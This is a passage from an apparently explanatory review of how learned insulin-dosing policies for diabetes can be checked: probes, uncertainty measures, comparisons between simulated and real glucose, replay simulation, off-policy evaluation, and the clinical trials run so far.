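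To test whether the policy anticipates lunch, the researcher could compare its 11:30 doses for two histories, one with an 8:00 breakfast and one without, holding glucose flat at 130 mg/dL for the last hour of both. Both histories would need the same earlier insulin doses, or the policy might respond to that difference instead. If the breakfast history alone raised the dose, the policy would be dosing for a lunch the patient might not eat.

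A plateau probe would help explain the low basal rate. The researcher would hold glucose at 240 mg/dL for four hours, once with a recent bolus in the insulin history and once without. If the policy kept insulin low only after the recent bolus, it would be accounting for insulin still active in the body. If it kept insulin low in both cases, its dosing would seem to rely on glucose falling by itself, although a badly designed reward could have the same effect.

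Artificial histories can mislead because a network's output can be erratic on inputs unlike anything in its training. It would be safer to repeat each probe in a running simulation, for example by making the liver release extra glucose so that a plateau develops naturally. The same probes should be run on a PID controller for comparison.

### Measuring how unfamiliar a situation is

Louis and colleagues proposed safeguarding their policy with a measure of epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty due to a lack of relevant experience. The measure does not require retraining the policy network. Diabeloop's patent, *Method for determining an uncertainty level of deep reinforcement learning network*, describes such a measure in detail.

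The method uses the output of the network's second-to-last layer, a list of numbers φ(x) that summarizes the patient's state x. It then fits a set of functions, called certificates, that should come out near zero for every training state. In the simplest version, each certificate is a weighted sum of the numbers in φ(x) plus a constant. The weights form the columns of a matrix C, and fitting minimizes

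(1/n) × Σ ‖Cᵀφ(xᵢ)‖² + λ‖CᵀC − I‖

where the sum runs over n training states and I is the identity matrix. The first term pushes the certificates toward zero on those states. The second, weighted by λ, stops them from all becoming zero everywhere or copying one another.

For example, suppose the layer has two outputs, and the second is always twice the first in training. The certificate (2 × first − second)/√5 is then zero on every training state. A new state with outputs 1 and 5 gives about −1.3, which marks it as unfamiliar. When the uncertainty is above a threshold, the device switches from the learned policy to another controller, such as PID.

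Diabeloop reports that the uncertainty rises with noise in the glucose readings, meal announcements or insulin records, so the check could catch some sensor faults. It is less suited to catching errors in the simulated body, because the early part of a plateau looks like an ordinary high after a meal. After several hours, the combination of high glucose, no food left to absorb and little recent insulin might be unfamiliar enough for PID to take over, but only if the activations in the network's second-to-last layer reflect the difference.

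The patent allows the certificates to be trained on simulated or real states, and this choice also matters. Real patients do have plateaus, so certificates fitted to their data could classify a plateau as familiar and leave the decision to a policy that has never trained on one. Simulated states would be better for catching this error. But the patent also describes tuning the threshold in simulation, to exclude states that lead to glucose below 54 or above 250 mg/dL within an hour. If simulated glucose always comes down, that tuning will underestimate the danger of waiting.

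*Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (Liu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) describes a controller that reduces or rejects doses when a learned glucose forecast is uncertain. The researchers are concerned about overdosing before meals and stacking corrections, both of which could follow from the habits above. They also evaluated their safeguard in the UVA/Padova simulator, so the test can't show whether the safeguard catches that simulator's errors.

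### Simple and flexible controllers

Beolet and colleagues argue more broadly that simple controllers tolerate a biased simulator better than flexible ones. Their example of a simple controller is PID combined with a meal bolus calculator and a rule that stops insulin when low glucose is predicted. In statistical terms, such a controller has high bias and low variance. Its fixed form keeps it from matching the best possible policy, but it changes little with the data used to tune it. They argue that better control requires a more flexible policy that can use a patient's individual physiology and past patterns, but that this flexibility also lets the policy learn the simulator's errors. Kwon and colleagues' finding that learned policies often broke their safety limits on new virtual patients fits this concern.

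Fox and colleagues' policy network is far more flexible than their PID controller, which has three weights and a target for each patient. The layer sizes they report imply that the network has about 150,000 weights. The PID controller's form also gives it some protection when glucose plateaus. At a steady 240 mg/dL with a target of 120, its accumulated error grows by 1,440 every hour, so it keeps raising the dose even if no plateau occurred during tuning.

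But this protection depends on the weights, and Fox and colleagues tuned those in the simulator as well. For three of the ten virtual adolescents, the tuning reduced the weights on the current and accumulated errors almost to zero. The weight on the current error was about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, compared with roughly 10⁻⁴ for most of the other adolescents. These controllers respond almost entirely to how much glucose has changed since the last reading, so they would give nearly the same insulin at a steady 240 mg/dL as at a steady 120. So tuning can make even a simple controller unresponsive to persistent high glucose if that scores well in the simulator. An engineer can still spot this problem in a PID controller by reading its three weights, which isn't possible with 150,000.

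## What recorded patient data can catch

Inspecting a policy shows how it doses, but not how those doses would affect a person. Pumps and glucose sensors have recorded how thousands of patients fared under other controllers. Researchers use these records to compare simulated glucose with real glucose, rerun a patient's recorded day with different insulin, or estimate a new policy's results from the records alone. None of these methods requires giving anyone an untested dose, so the records rarely contain the outcomes of the unusual doses that a learned policy might choose.

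### Comparing simulated with real glucose

According to Visentin, nobody had validated the UVA/Padova simulator against clinical data when the thesis project began, although Kovatchev and colleagues had already checked it against a few sets of patient traces. The comparison with 24 patients mentioned earlier was meant to fill this gap, and Visentin and colleagues published a match with a clinical trial's glucose traces in 2014. *Personalized blood glucose prediction*, a paper on forecasting, cites a trial comparison as proof that the virtual patients represent how glucose differs between people. That claim is about a population, and a simulator can produce the right mix of high and low traces while still being wrong about how one more unit of insulin would affect any of those patients.

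Other comparisons use summary measures such as time in range. Vettoretti, Facchinetti and colleagues (2018), in *Type 1 diabetes patient decision simulator for in silico testing*, tested a simulator that adds patients' own treatment decisions to a model of the body. Roquemen-Echeverri, Kushner and colleagues (2025), in *A Physiologically-Constrained Neural Network Digital Twin Framework for Replicating Glucose Dynamics*, built digital twins (models each fitted to one person) for 394 people from an exercise study. They trained a neural network on simulated patients, then added a smaller correction learned from each person's own data. Beolet and colleagues report results for Diabeloop's commercial controller, DBLG1, in both 100 real patients and a simulator, which allows a similar comparison.

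| Comparison | Time in range, real | Time in range, simulated | Time below range, real | Time below range, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vettoretti and colleagues | 61.8% | 63.6% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| Roquemen-Echeverri and colleagues | 74.4% | 75.1% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| Beolet and colleagues, DBLG1 | 68.4% | 69.9% | 1.3% | 3.6% |

The figures are means, except for time below range in the first row, where they are medians. Time in range agrees to within two points in every row. Time below range agrees much less well, with simulated values ranging from a third too low to almost three times the recorded value. Beolet and colleagues did not design their figures as a validation, and real patients often eat sugar when their glucose drops, so part of that gap may come from behavior rather than the simulated body. Still, insulin overdoses do harm by causing low glucose, and a simulator can match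 time in range closely while misestimating time below range.

The statistical evidence for these matches also varies. Vettoretti and colleagues found no significant difference between real and simulated patients, but a test with too little data can miss a real difference. Roquemen-Echeverri and colleagues used equivalence tests, which require evidence that the difference is smaller than a margin set in advance. But time in range varied more among the twins (a standard deviation of 21.2 points) than among the people (15.4), so some twins must differ noticeably from the person they represent. The comparison also used five-hour stretches of data, which gives errors little time to build up.

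*Simulating Realistic Continuous Glucose Monitor Time Series By Data Augmentation* (2025) presents a method that learns the patterns of sensor errors and missing readings in four sets of real data and adds them to simulated glucose. If the result is realistic, a forecasting program should do about as well on it as on real data. With errors and gaps combined, the method came significantly closer to that goal than ordinary random noise and random gaps did on every data set except OhioT1DM, a public set of records from 12 adults. The study found that forecasting performance differed significantly between simulated and real data, so a controller that trains on simulated readings probably has an easier task than it would in a patient. But the study didn't test a controller, so it can't show whether any policy depends on the cleaner readings.

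Most of these matches were shown for only one way of dosing. In *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*, the virtual patients' results did not differ significantly from those of real people when both groups had the same meals, exercise and control algorithm. The paper argues that researchers can now use any control algorithm with these virtual patients, but its evidence covers only the doses that one algorithm gave. A learned policy that gave a much larger bolus, or gave it before a meal, would rely on parts of the model that the comparison did not test.

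### When food and insulin always come together

Simple arithmetic shows why ordinary records say so little about unusual doses. Suppose each gram of carbohydrate raises a patient's glucose by a mg/dL and each unit of insulin lowers it by b. After a meal of C grams and a bolus of I units, the net change is

aC − bI

If the patient always takes one unit per 10 grams, then I = C/10, and the net change becomes

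(a − b/10) × C

The records then determine only the value in brackets. In a patient with a = 4 and b = 40, that value is zero, because the insulin exactly offsets the food. A model with a = 2 and b = 20 also gives zero, as does an absurd one with a = −1 and b = −10, in which food lowers glucose and insulin raises it. All three pairs of values fit the records equally well.

They disagree as soon as the dose changes. If the patient starts at 140 mg/dL, eats 60 grams of carbohydrate and takes 8 units of insulin instead of 6, glucose will fall to 60 mg/dL. The model with a = 2 and b = 20 predicts 100 mg/dL, which looks like an excellent result.

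Real patient records give some evidence of insulin's effect apart from that of meals, because patients misjudge meals, take correction doses without eating, and inject early or late. Closed-loop systems also change the basal rate all day. Even so, a year of records can contain very little of this evidence. The Padova group's tracer measurements reduce this problem for the UVA/Padova model, but a model trained only on patient records lacks such measurements.

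### Neural simulators trained on OpenAPS records

A neural network trained on patient records could in principle learn the effects of exercise, stress and other factors that the usual equations omit. Emerson, McConville and Guy (2023), in *The Safety Challenges of Deep Learning in Real-World Type 1 Diabetes Management*, tested this idea on the OpenAPS Data Commons, which held data from 184 donors, mostly users of do-it-yourself closed-loop systems. They kept the 18 donors with suitable demographic data and software that logged every insulin dose, including the default basal rate. This left about 1.6 million samples.

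Emerson and colleagues compared the network with the Hovorka model and with a hybrid network whose structure forces carbohydrate to raise glucose and insulin to lower it. When predicting glucose five minutes ahead, the unconstrained network's median error was 3.5 mg/dL lower than the Hovorka model's and 1.9 mg/dL lower than the hybrid's. The comparison slightly disadvantaged the Hovorka model, because they derived its parameters from body weight and default values instead of fitting them to each person.

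They then used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs, to estimate what the network had learned. On balance, insulin raised the network's predictions of glucose over the next four hours, and carbohydrate lowered its predictions for about 50 and 95 minutes after a meal. SHAP assumes that the inputs vary independently, which food and insulin don't, so the exact sizes of these effects are unreliable. But both effects are in the wrong direction, as one would expect if the network had confused two inputs that usually occur together.

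The network's advantage was largest when glucose was low, where its median error was 5.5 mg/dL below the Hovorka model's. Emerson and colleagues suspect that this is partly because people often treat a low with sugar and don't log it. A physiological model can't predict the resulting rise without a record of the sugar, but the network can learn from past data that glucose tends to rise after a low.

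They tried two repairs: removing days with unusual carbohydrate totals, and adding meals wherever glucose differed sharply from the Hovorka model's predictions. After the first repair, insulin lowered glucose at each of the four hourly checks, but carbohydrate now lowered it too at the third and fourth. After the second, carbohydrate raised glucose as it should. The paper's text describes insulin's effect after this repair as purely negative, but its table shows insulin raising glucose at the four-hour check.

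Exercise also remained a problem. Emerson and colleagues trained a network on about 18 months of data from one person who logged around four exercise sessions a day. Adding exercise times to the network's inputs did not reduce its error, and neither did separating walking from harder exercise. Real data alone did not fill this gap in the simulator, though more detailed records might.

For reinforcement learning, the confusion between insulin and food is more worrying than the missing exercise effect. If insulin raises glucose in a simulator, an agent could learn to treat low glucose by giving more insulin. The usual equations are flawed, but in them insulin correctly lowers glucose.

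### Accurate forecasts and bad doses

*Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting* measures how badly a forecaster can choose insulin doses even when it predicts glucose well. The experiment used the simulator simglucose, where researchers can check the true effect of any dose. It compared two forecasters. The first was a neural network trained on records of ten virtual adults following the basal-bolus rule. The second came from Loop, an open-source closed-loop system, and models the effects of food and insulin separately.

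On new days under the basal-bolus rule, the network's 30-minute forecasts were typically off by 11.6 mg/dL, compared with 18.5 for Loop's. The researchers then used each forecaster to choose meal boluses. At every meal, the program drew 50 random bolus sizes, forecast the next four hours of glucose for each, and gave the bolus with the lowest forecast Magni risk. Patients spent 77.1% of the time in range with the network's forecasts and 86.2% with Loop's, and they had fewer lows with Loop's.

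Errors in the four-hour forecasts explain the reversal. When a meal and bolus resembled those in the training data, the network's error was 22.7 mg/dL, less than half of Loop's 48.7 mg/dL. For other combinations, the network's error rose to 62.8 mg/dL, while Loop's barely changed, at 50.4 mg/dL. Choosing the best of 50 forecasts makes the problem worse, through the same mechanism as model exploitation.

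This experiment took place entirely in a simulator, so it can't show how large the problem is in people. It does show that low forecast error on recorded data is weak evidence that a model is safe for choosing doses.

Basu, Kondrup and colleagues used this type of forecast test in *Bootstrapping Personalized Insulin Therapy via Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* to argue that their glucose model generalizes to real data. They trained the model on a simulated adult from simglucose and tested it on one person from the OhioT1DM dataset. It predicted the correct glucose zone (low, target or high) 91.3% of the time.

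This test was easy in several ways. The model predicted only one five-minute step ahead, and glucose seldom changes zone that quickly. Basu and colleagues discarded every reading below 70 or above 200 mg/dL, so the test included no real hypoglycemia. They also left out the patient's boluses, which were the largest insulin doses, so the score can't be evidence that the model predicts what a bolus does.

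### Rerunning a recorded day

Replay simulation starts from a real patient's day and changes only the treatment. *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction* explains how the open-source program ReplayBG does this. The program fits a model of glucose and insulin to one person's recorded readings, meals and doses, then runs it over the same hours with different insulin or food.

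No model reproduces a real day exactly, so some replay methods add a leftover signal. This is an extra input that pushes the model's glucose up or down until it follows the recorded trace. It represents whatever the model failed to explain, such as an unlogged snack or a long walk. The method then keeps the signal fixed while it changes the insulin. If M is the model, u the recorded insulin, m the meals and w the leftover signal, the calculation is

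1. find w so that M(u, m, w) matches the recorded glucose;
2. compute M(u′, m, w) with the new insulin u′.

This could be a good way to look for simulator gaming, because the leftover signal brings real disturbances into the test. In the low-basal case, a researcher could pick a day when a patient's glucose stayed near 240 mg/dL for hours. The signal would keep glucose up in the replay too, so a policy that relied on glucose falling by itself would leave the patient's glucose high. Running a PID controller on the same day would show whether a conventional controller did better.

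The method fails when the leftover signal should have changed along with the insulin. Suppose each unit lowers a patient's glucose by 40 mg/dL, but the model uses 20. The patient starts at 220 and takes 2 units, which brings glucose to 140. The model predicts 180, so the method adds a leftover signal of −40 to make up the difference.

| | 2 units (recorded) | 4 units (new) |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 180 | 140 |
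| Model plus leftover signal | 140 | 100 |
| Real patient | 140 | 60 |

The replay matches the recorded day perfectly but predicts a healthy 100 mg/dL for a dose that would cause low blood sugar. Later methods reduce this error by fitting each person's insulin sensitivity and meal absorption before calculating the leftover signal. But a single day may not contain enough information to estimate sensitivity well, as the earlier arithmetic shows.

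The patient's behavior can also distort the replay. If someone drank juice to treat a low and didn't log it, the juice's effect on glucose becomes part of the leftover signal. A more cautious policy might have prevented the low, but the replay still includes that effect, so glucose ends up too high and the policy looks worse than it is. A more aggressive policy might have caused further lows. The patient would have treated those with more sugar, which the replay doesn't include.

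A blocked infusion set would be even more misleading. The recorded insulin never reached the patient, so glucose was higher than the model predicted, and the leftover signal accounts for the difference. But the replay treats all the new insulin as delivered, so a policy that responded with repeated doses would appear to bring glucose down.

Adding physiology to the model leaves less for the signal to account for. The model in *New model of glucose-insulin regulation characterizes effects of physical activity* includes exercise, so a replay can vary the exercise itself. In one example, a participant exercised for 41 minutes at 70% of maximum oxygen uptake, and the researchers replayed the day with easier sessions and with sessions lasting 21 to 81 minutes. There are no measurements from those alternative days, so the example shows that the model can simulate them, but not that its predictions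 are right.

In *ReplayBG*, Cappon and Vettoretti report high accuracy when insulin and carbohydrate change. They tested this on 100 virtual patients from the UVA/Padova simulator, so their test can't detect errors that ReplayBG shares with that simulator. Roquemen-Echeverri and colleagues point out that a more comprehensive evaluation on real data is still lacking.

A clinical trial partly supports a replay method from the University of Virginia. The method estimated time in range at 84.9% for a hybrid closed-loop system, compared with 84.3% in the trial, and at 76.6% for a fully automated system, compared with 77.4%. Its estimates of time below range did not pass the equivalence test. Replay therefore seems useful for comparing time in range after modest treatment changes, but less reliable for predicting the low glucose that an aggressive policy might cause.

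### Scoring a policy from records alone

Off-policy evaluation needs no model of the body. It estimates how a new policy would perform from records collected under a different one. Beolet and colleagues used a method called fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), which trains a neural network to satisfy

Q(sₜ, aₜ) = c(sₜ, aₜ) + γ × Q(sₜ₊₁, π(sₜ₊₁))

Here sₜ is the patient's state at step t, aₜ is the recorded dose, and c is the score for that step. Q is the expected total discounted score if the patient receives that dose now and the new policy π chooses every later dose.

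Each recorded step supplies a state, a dose and the next state. The only other input to the equation is the dose the new policy would give in the next state, which a researcher can get by running the policy on a computer. Training starts with a rough guess for Q, calculates the equation's right-hand side for every recorded step, moves Q toward those values, and repeats.

The score c doesn't have to be the reward that trained the policy. Beolet and colleagues used the binary reward described earlier, which is 1 in range and 0 otherwise. A patient who stayed in range forever would then collect

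1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

which is 100 at γ = 0.99. Time in range is therefore (1 − γ) × Q, so a Q of 74 means 74%. Scoring 1 only below 70 mg/dL gives time below range in the same way. This avoids the problem of judging a policy by a badly written reward, and the results are in units that doctors use.

The conversion is exact only when averaged over the situations the new policy would create, but the recorded situations come from the old controller. With γ = 0.99, about half the weight falls on the first six hours, when glucose still partly reflects the old controller's doses. Estimates made from recorded states are therefore biased toward the old controller's results.

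A more serious problem is that the network also has to estimate Q for doses the old controller rarely gave. Suppose a patient's glucose is 172 mg/dL, and the old controller always gave about 1 unit per hour in that state. If the new policy would give 4, the records contain no example of what happens next, and the network has to extrapolate. The estimates are therefore least reliable where the new policy differs most from past treatment, which is also where simulator gaming would be most likely to appear.

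Patient records would still reveal some harmful dosing patterns. If commercial controllers had sometimes kept basal insulin low while a patient's glucose stayed high, the records would show what happened, and fitted Q evaluation (FQE) could estimate a poor time in range for a policy that always did so. A policy that gave insulin before an expected lunch would be much harder to evaluate, because few controllers dose for unannounced meals.

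Basu and colleagues chose not to evaluate their policies on patient records. They argue that records can only be used to evaluate the treatment patients received, because the outcomes of other treatments are missing. That seems too strict for a policy that mostly chooses doses found in the records, but it's a sound objection to using FQE on a policy that chooses doses unlike the recorded ones. Reporting how often similar doses occur in the data would help readers judge which case applies.

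### Offline learning from 100 patients

The earlier experiments with offline learning used simulated data, but Beolet and colleagues also trained policies on patient records. They used 6.9 million five-minute steps, about 65 years of data, from 100 randomly selected DBLG1 users who had agreed to share their data. The agent could set an insulin rate between 0 and 10 units per hour. A conventional calculator gave boluses for announced meals, and a separate rule stopped all insulin when it predicted low glucose.

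An agent trained this way can't learn to exploit a simulator during training, because it never tries doses on a virtual patient. But Beolet and colleagues compared their trained policies in a simulator. The best one, trained with TD3-BC, reached 74.4% time in range, compared with 69.9% for DBLG1, and spent 2.7% of the time below range, compared with 3.6%. Without meal announcements, its lead in time in range grew to 8 percentage points. Another policy, trained on the same records with conservative Q-learning, reached only 57.8% time in range and spent 9.9% of the time below range, so training on real data doesn't guarantee a good policy.

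The improvement in lows is hard to interpret. DBLG1's time below range was 2.3 points higher in this simulator than in the real patients, while the learned policy's advantage was only 0.9 points. An error in how the simulator produces lows could easily account for that advantage. Choosing the best policy by its simulator results could also favor one that benefits from the simulator's errors, though much less than training in the simulator would. Beolet and colleagues describe success in simulation as necessary but not sufficient.

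They used no simulator when they personalized the policy for 25 other patients. They divided each patient's records, which covered 333 days on average, into four consecutive parts. They used the first to adapt the policy, the second to train the FQE networks, the third to select the best version, and the last to test it. Without this separation, a policy could score well by exploiting errors in the network that evaluates it.

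In the reported results, personalization raised estimated time in range by 1 percentage point on average and left time above range unchanged. The lowest estimated time in range for any patient rose from 38% to 50%. But time below range also rose by 1 percentage point, or about 14 minutes a day, which would be a real drawback.

That last figure is doubtful. The three shares must add up to 100%, so time in range and time below range can't both rise by 1 point while time above range stays the same, even allowing for rounding. Beolet and colleagues also write that all the measures improved on average. A 1-point fall in time below range would be consistent with both the 100% total and that statement, so "increases" may be a mistake. If it isn't, the estimates from the separately trained FQE networks are inconsistent by an amount as large as the reported benefit.

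Another check compared the personalized policy's doses with the glucose level half an hour later. When glucose turned out to be above 200 mg/dL, the personalized policy would have given more insulin than the original one, and when glucose was lower, it would have given less. This is encouraging but depends on the assumption that insulin has its largest effect after about 30 minutes. In the Hovorka model used in the OpenAPS study, the peak is at 55 minutes. Giving more insulin before a high can also be a mistake if glucose was about to fall anyway.

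Beolet and colleagues warn that FQE is better at ranking policies than at estimating their exact results. An average gain of 1 point is therefore weak evidence of a benefit, and none of the 25 patients used the personalized policy. A simple extra test would be to run FQE on DBLG1 itself and compare the estimate with its users' actual time in range.

### Records that reverse cause and effect

Even a good evaluation method can fail if researchers distort the records first. Hospital staff measure glucose and change insulin at irregular times, but most learning software is built for regular time steps. Researchers therefore often divide records into fixed intervals and average what happened in each, a practice called binning. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) tested whether binning harms the policies learned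 from such data. They also reviewed 50 healthcare studies of offline reinforcement learning, of which 43 had changed the timing of their data in this or a similar way and 45 evaluated their policies only on past records.

The researchers began with 12,238 intensive-care patients who had received insulin through a vein. They looked for cases where staff raised the insulin rate in response to high glucose or cut it in response to low glucose. Grouping the data into time bins reversed the apparent order of the glucose reading and the insulin change in more than 70% of these cases.

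Suppose a nurse measures a glucose level of 250 mg/dL at 10:40 and raises the insulin rate at 10:54. With two-hour bins, the software pairs the insulin given between 10:00 and 12:00 with the average glucose from 8:00 to 10:00. The reading of 250 falls in the same bin as the insulin, so it looks like a result of the higher dose in the processed data. A policy trained on enough of these cases could learn that insulin raises glucose, the same mistake the OpenAPS network made.

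Frost and colleagues switched to a modified version of simglucose because they needed patients they could treat repeatedly to measure the effect on treatment. They used 18 virtual patients for training, 6 for choosing settings and 6 for testing. Each insulin decision stayed in effect for a random period between 10 minutes and 2 hours. A moderately skilled learned policy, standing in for a clinician, generated 10 million steps of data.

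They then trained three offline algorithms on the original data, on data binned at two or four hours, and on data in which every 10-minute step was a separate decision. One algorithm imitated the recorded doses, and the other two were designed to improve on them. Each combination of algorithm and dataset had 50 training runs.

The two algorithms designed to improve on the clinician did so substantially when trained on the original data. With four-hour bins, every policy did worse than the clinician, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original data. Two-hour bins reduced performance less, but those policies did not beat the clinician either.

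FQE did not reveal the harm when it used the same binned data. It predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than those the policies achieved, which only matched the clinician's or were worse. On the original data, its predictions were reasonably accurate. The policy and its evaluation were trained on the same false sequence of events, so the evaluation overrated the same ineffective doses that the policy favored. Evaluating on separate patients doesn't solve this if their records are processed the same way.

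Binning is probably a smaller problem for home closed-loop data, because sensors and pumps already work in steps of about five minutes. When Emerson and colleagues rounded the OpenAPS data to the nearest five minutes, no event moved by more than two and a half minutes. Binning is a bigger problem for policies trained on hospital records, and perhaps for those trained on handwritten injection logs.

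FQE's good performance on the original data may also be hard to repeat with real patients. The simulated clinician chose its doses partly at random, so the data included different doses in similar situations. The records listed every meal, and simglucose patients do not fall ill or exercise. Frost and colleagues showed that FQE can work under these favorable conditions, but not that it can detect a policy that exploits simglucose, because they also checked its predictions on simglucose patients.

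### Which simulator gaps each check could expose

The table applies these limits to gaps in simglucose. Its ratings are inferences that assume frequent sensor readings, complete insulin records and records of most meals. "Caught" means the check would probably expose the gap or a policy that relied on it. "Partly" means it would do so only if the records contained enough similar events and doses.

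| Gap in the simulator | Comparing traces | Replay | FQE | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose that stays high after a meal | Caught | Caught | Partly | The leftover signal keeps glucose high, while FQE needs examples of low insulin during a plateau |
| Irregular or skipped meals | Caught | Caught | Partly | Replay can use the recorded mealtimes, but few records include insulin given before an unannounced meal |
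| Sensor errors | Caught | Missed | Partly | Replay treats a false reading as a real change in glucose |
| Insulin sensitivity that varies over the day | Partly | Partly | Partly | One day's records often can't separate a change in sensitivity from a misjudged meal |
| Stronger insulin action at low glucose | Partly | Missed | Partly | Patients interrupt lows with sugar, and a replay model may share the error |
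| Exercise | Partly | Partly | Partly | The leftover signal includes the fall in glucose, but does not grow when the insulin dose does |
| Illness and stress | Partly | Partly | Partly | These events are uncommon, and people seldom label them |
| Blocked infusion set | Partly | Missed | Partly | Pumps log insulin that never arrived, and replay assumes that the new doses do arrive |

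## What trials in people have tested

Patient records rarely show what happens after an unusual dose, so the most direct test of a learned policy is to use it to dose people. By December 2026, researchers had started at least five trials of insulin dosing based on reinforcement learning. None is publicly known to have used a policy trained in UVA/Padova or simglucose, though one at the University of Virginia may have, since its public record doesn't list where the policy was trained. *Metabolic Responses to Exercise and Nutritional Strategies in Type 1 Diabetes*, a 2026 review, still classifies reinforcement-learning dosing as a research tool.

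### Insulin before meals at the University of Virginia

The Virginia trial uses AIDANET, an experimental closed-loop system that can run without meal announcements. Its Bolus Priming System gives larger doses automatically. The original version uses the last 30 minutes of data. According to the trial's registry record, as copied by the website Syfrah, a new version trained by reinforcement learning searches three days of glucose and insulin data for patterns to give a better dose before meals. If that means giving insulin before the person starts eating, the new version could make the mistake described earlier and dose for a lunch the person never eats.

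UVA School of Medicine's *New UVA Clinical Trial Explores AI-Powered Insulin Delivery for Better Diabetes Care* (2025) reports that a computer simulation helped the trial win FDA approval. The university's own simulator is the most likely candidate for both that simulation and the training, but the announcement doesn't name the simulator. Anas El Fathi, one of the trial's leaders, had already co-written a paper on learned mealtime dosing, *Attention Networks for Personalized Mealtime Insulin Dosing* (El Fathi, Pryor and Breton, 2024), but no public source confirms that the trial uses the agent from that paper.

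The plan was for 16 adults to use standard AIDANET at home for a week, then each version for 18 hours at a supervised hotel, in random order. They would then use the new version at home for a week under remote monitoring. The main outcome is time in range during the hotel sessions, which run from 6 p.m. to noon and include dinner and breakfast, so it can't show what the policy does when someone skips a meal. The week at home on the new version might, but everyone uses the standard version at home first, so a difference between the two weeks could have other causes.

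The trial was due to end in July 2025. It was still recruiting when its record was last updated that May, and no results seem to have been published. ClinicalTrialsFind's *Effectiveness of Artificial-Intelligence (AI) Bolus Priming* describes a longer trial with 50 adults, registered by the same center and due to finish in April 2027. Participants will spend four weeks on an AI version of AIDANET, two on the standard version and two on a hybrid closed loop. According to Tundra Space's *Effectiveness of Artificial-Intelligence (AI) Bolus Priming*, the AI version learns meal patterns. Four weeks should include some late and skipped meals, so this trial is more likely to expose a policy that depends on regular meals.

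### Advisers that learn from the person

The Adaptive Basal-Bolus Advisor (ABBA), from Stavroula Mougiakakou's group in Bern, does most of its learning after a patient starts using it. It recommends doses for people who inject insulin. Panagiotou, Brigato and colleagues (2025), in *Personalised Insulin Adjustment with Reinforcement Learning*, give its bolus formula as

bolus = (carbohydrate / ratio + (glucose − target) / correction factor) × PS − insulin still active

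PS is a multiplier for the person's current physiological state. For example, a 70-gram meal at a ratio of 10 requires 7 units, and glucose 40 mg/dL above target at a correction factor of 40 requires 1 more. With a PS of 0.9 and one unit of insulin still active, the bolus is (7 + 1) × 0.9 − 1 = 6.2 units. ABBA learns a separate ratio and PS for breakfast, lunch and dinner, and also adjusts the daily basal dose.

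For the first two weeks, the person follows a standard adviser and wears a CGM. ABBA uses those data to calculate its starting weights and learning settings, then keeps adjusting the weights as new glucose readings come in. The published design implies 18 weights for calculating doses, compared with about 150,000 in Fox and colleagues' network. A separate supervisory rule shifts each carbohydrate ratio toward more insulin if glucose was high after the same meal the day before, and toward less if it was low.

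ABBA fits its weights to a real person, so it has little chance to learn a virtual patient's quirks. Simulator errors could still have influenced its design, which Panagiotou and colleagues tested on 101 virtual adults with type 1 diabetes and 101 with type 2. ARTORG Center's *AI for personalized diabetes management* reports that a first feasibility study in adults with type 1 diabetes has taken place, but gives no results.

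A much larger trial, described in Eurice's *Personalising Diabetes Care in Europe and Beyond*, has since begun. It involves about 500 people with type 1 or type 2 diabetes in four countries, over 22 weeks. Their app combines ABBA with automated meal analysis, so it may be hard to tell how much the dosing policy contributed to the result.

In a trial at McGill University, Jafar, Kobayati and colleagues (2024) tested a reinforcement-learning adviser for 16 weeks in 15 adults with type 1 diabetes who injected their insulin. It personalized doses for high-fat meals, which need more insulin, and for meals followed by aerobic exercise, which need less. An app recorded the fat content of meals and the type and timing of exercise, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *A learning algorithm for MDI individuals with type 1 diabetes*. This feasibility trial had no comparison group, so it can't show whether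 a conventional bolus calculator would have done better.

### A policy trained on a model of hospital patients

Wang and colleagues' 2023 trial in type 2 diabetes is more relevant to the simulator problem. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, they trained a policy by having it interact with a model of patients built from hospital records. The policy could therefore have exploited errors in that model, as another policy might exploit errors in simglucose.

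One trial tested the system in 16 patients with type 2 diabetes. Average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L (about 200 to 155 mg/dL), and nobody had severe hypoglycemia. All the patients received the learned treatment, so closer medical attention could explain some of the improvement. The drop also doesn't show whether the patient model had predicted the effects of the doses correctly. Many people with type 2 diabetes still make some insulin of their own, so the result is weak evidence about how the system would work in type 1.

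In a randomized trial summarized by Consultant360, an AI dosing adviser did no worse than senior physicians in treating hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. The adviser may not have used reinforcement learning. Treatment lasted only five days, and the investigators warned that the results may not apply to people with acute illness or high glucose caused by stress. The UVA/Padova simulator also leaves out those conditions.

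### Networks that copy a controller

Another University of Virginia trial, led by Boris Kovatchev, tested a neural network that reproduces an existing controller. UVA Health's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* reports that 15 adults used the network and an advanced conventional controller for 20 hours each at a hotel, while keeping to their daily routines as closely as possible. Time in range was 86% with the network and 87% with the conventional controller. The network needed about a sixth of the computing power, which would help it run on a pump.

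Six adults used a smaller network of this kind at home for a week. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomized trials, reports that 99% of the network's small automatic doses were within 0.0317 units of the original algorithm's. For Fox and colleagues' Adult 1, that much insulin changes glucose by about 1 mg/dL. If the network dosed every five minutes and always erred by that amount in the same direction, an hour of errors would change glucose by about 14 mg/dL.

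The success of such a network shows that a neural network can safely run a pump for a short time, but not that a policy trained by reinforcement learning would be safe. The network copies doses instead of maximizing a reward.

AIDANET has also done well in a larger trial. *Safety and Feasibility of a Fully Automated Insulin Delivery System* (Moscoso-Vasquez, Ekhlaspour and colleagues, 2026) compared a week on AIDANET without meal boluses with a week on participants' usual hybrid systems. According to Close Concerns' *ATTD 2026 Day #2 Highlights* (2026), the trial had 34 participants and began with five supervised days at a hotel. It met its goal of showing that average glucose was no more than 10 mg/dL worse with AIDANET. The system includes a neural network and a meal detector but keeps the safety protections of earlier controllers. The report doesn't describe any part of it as trained by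 reinforcement learning.

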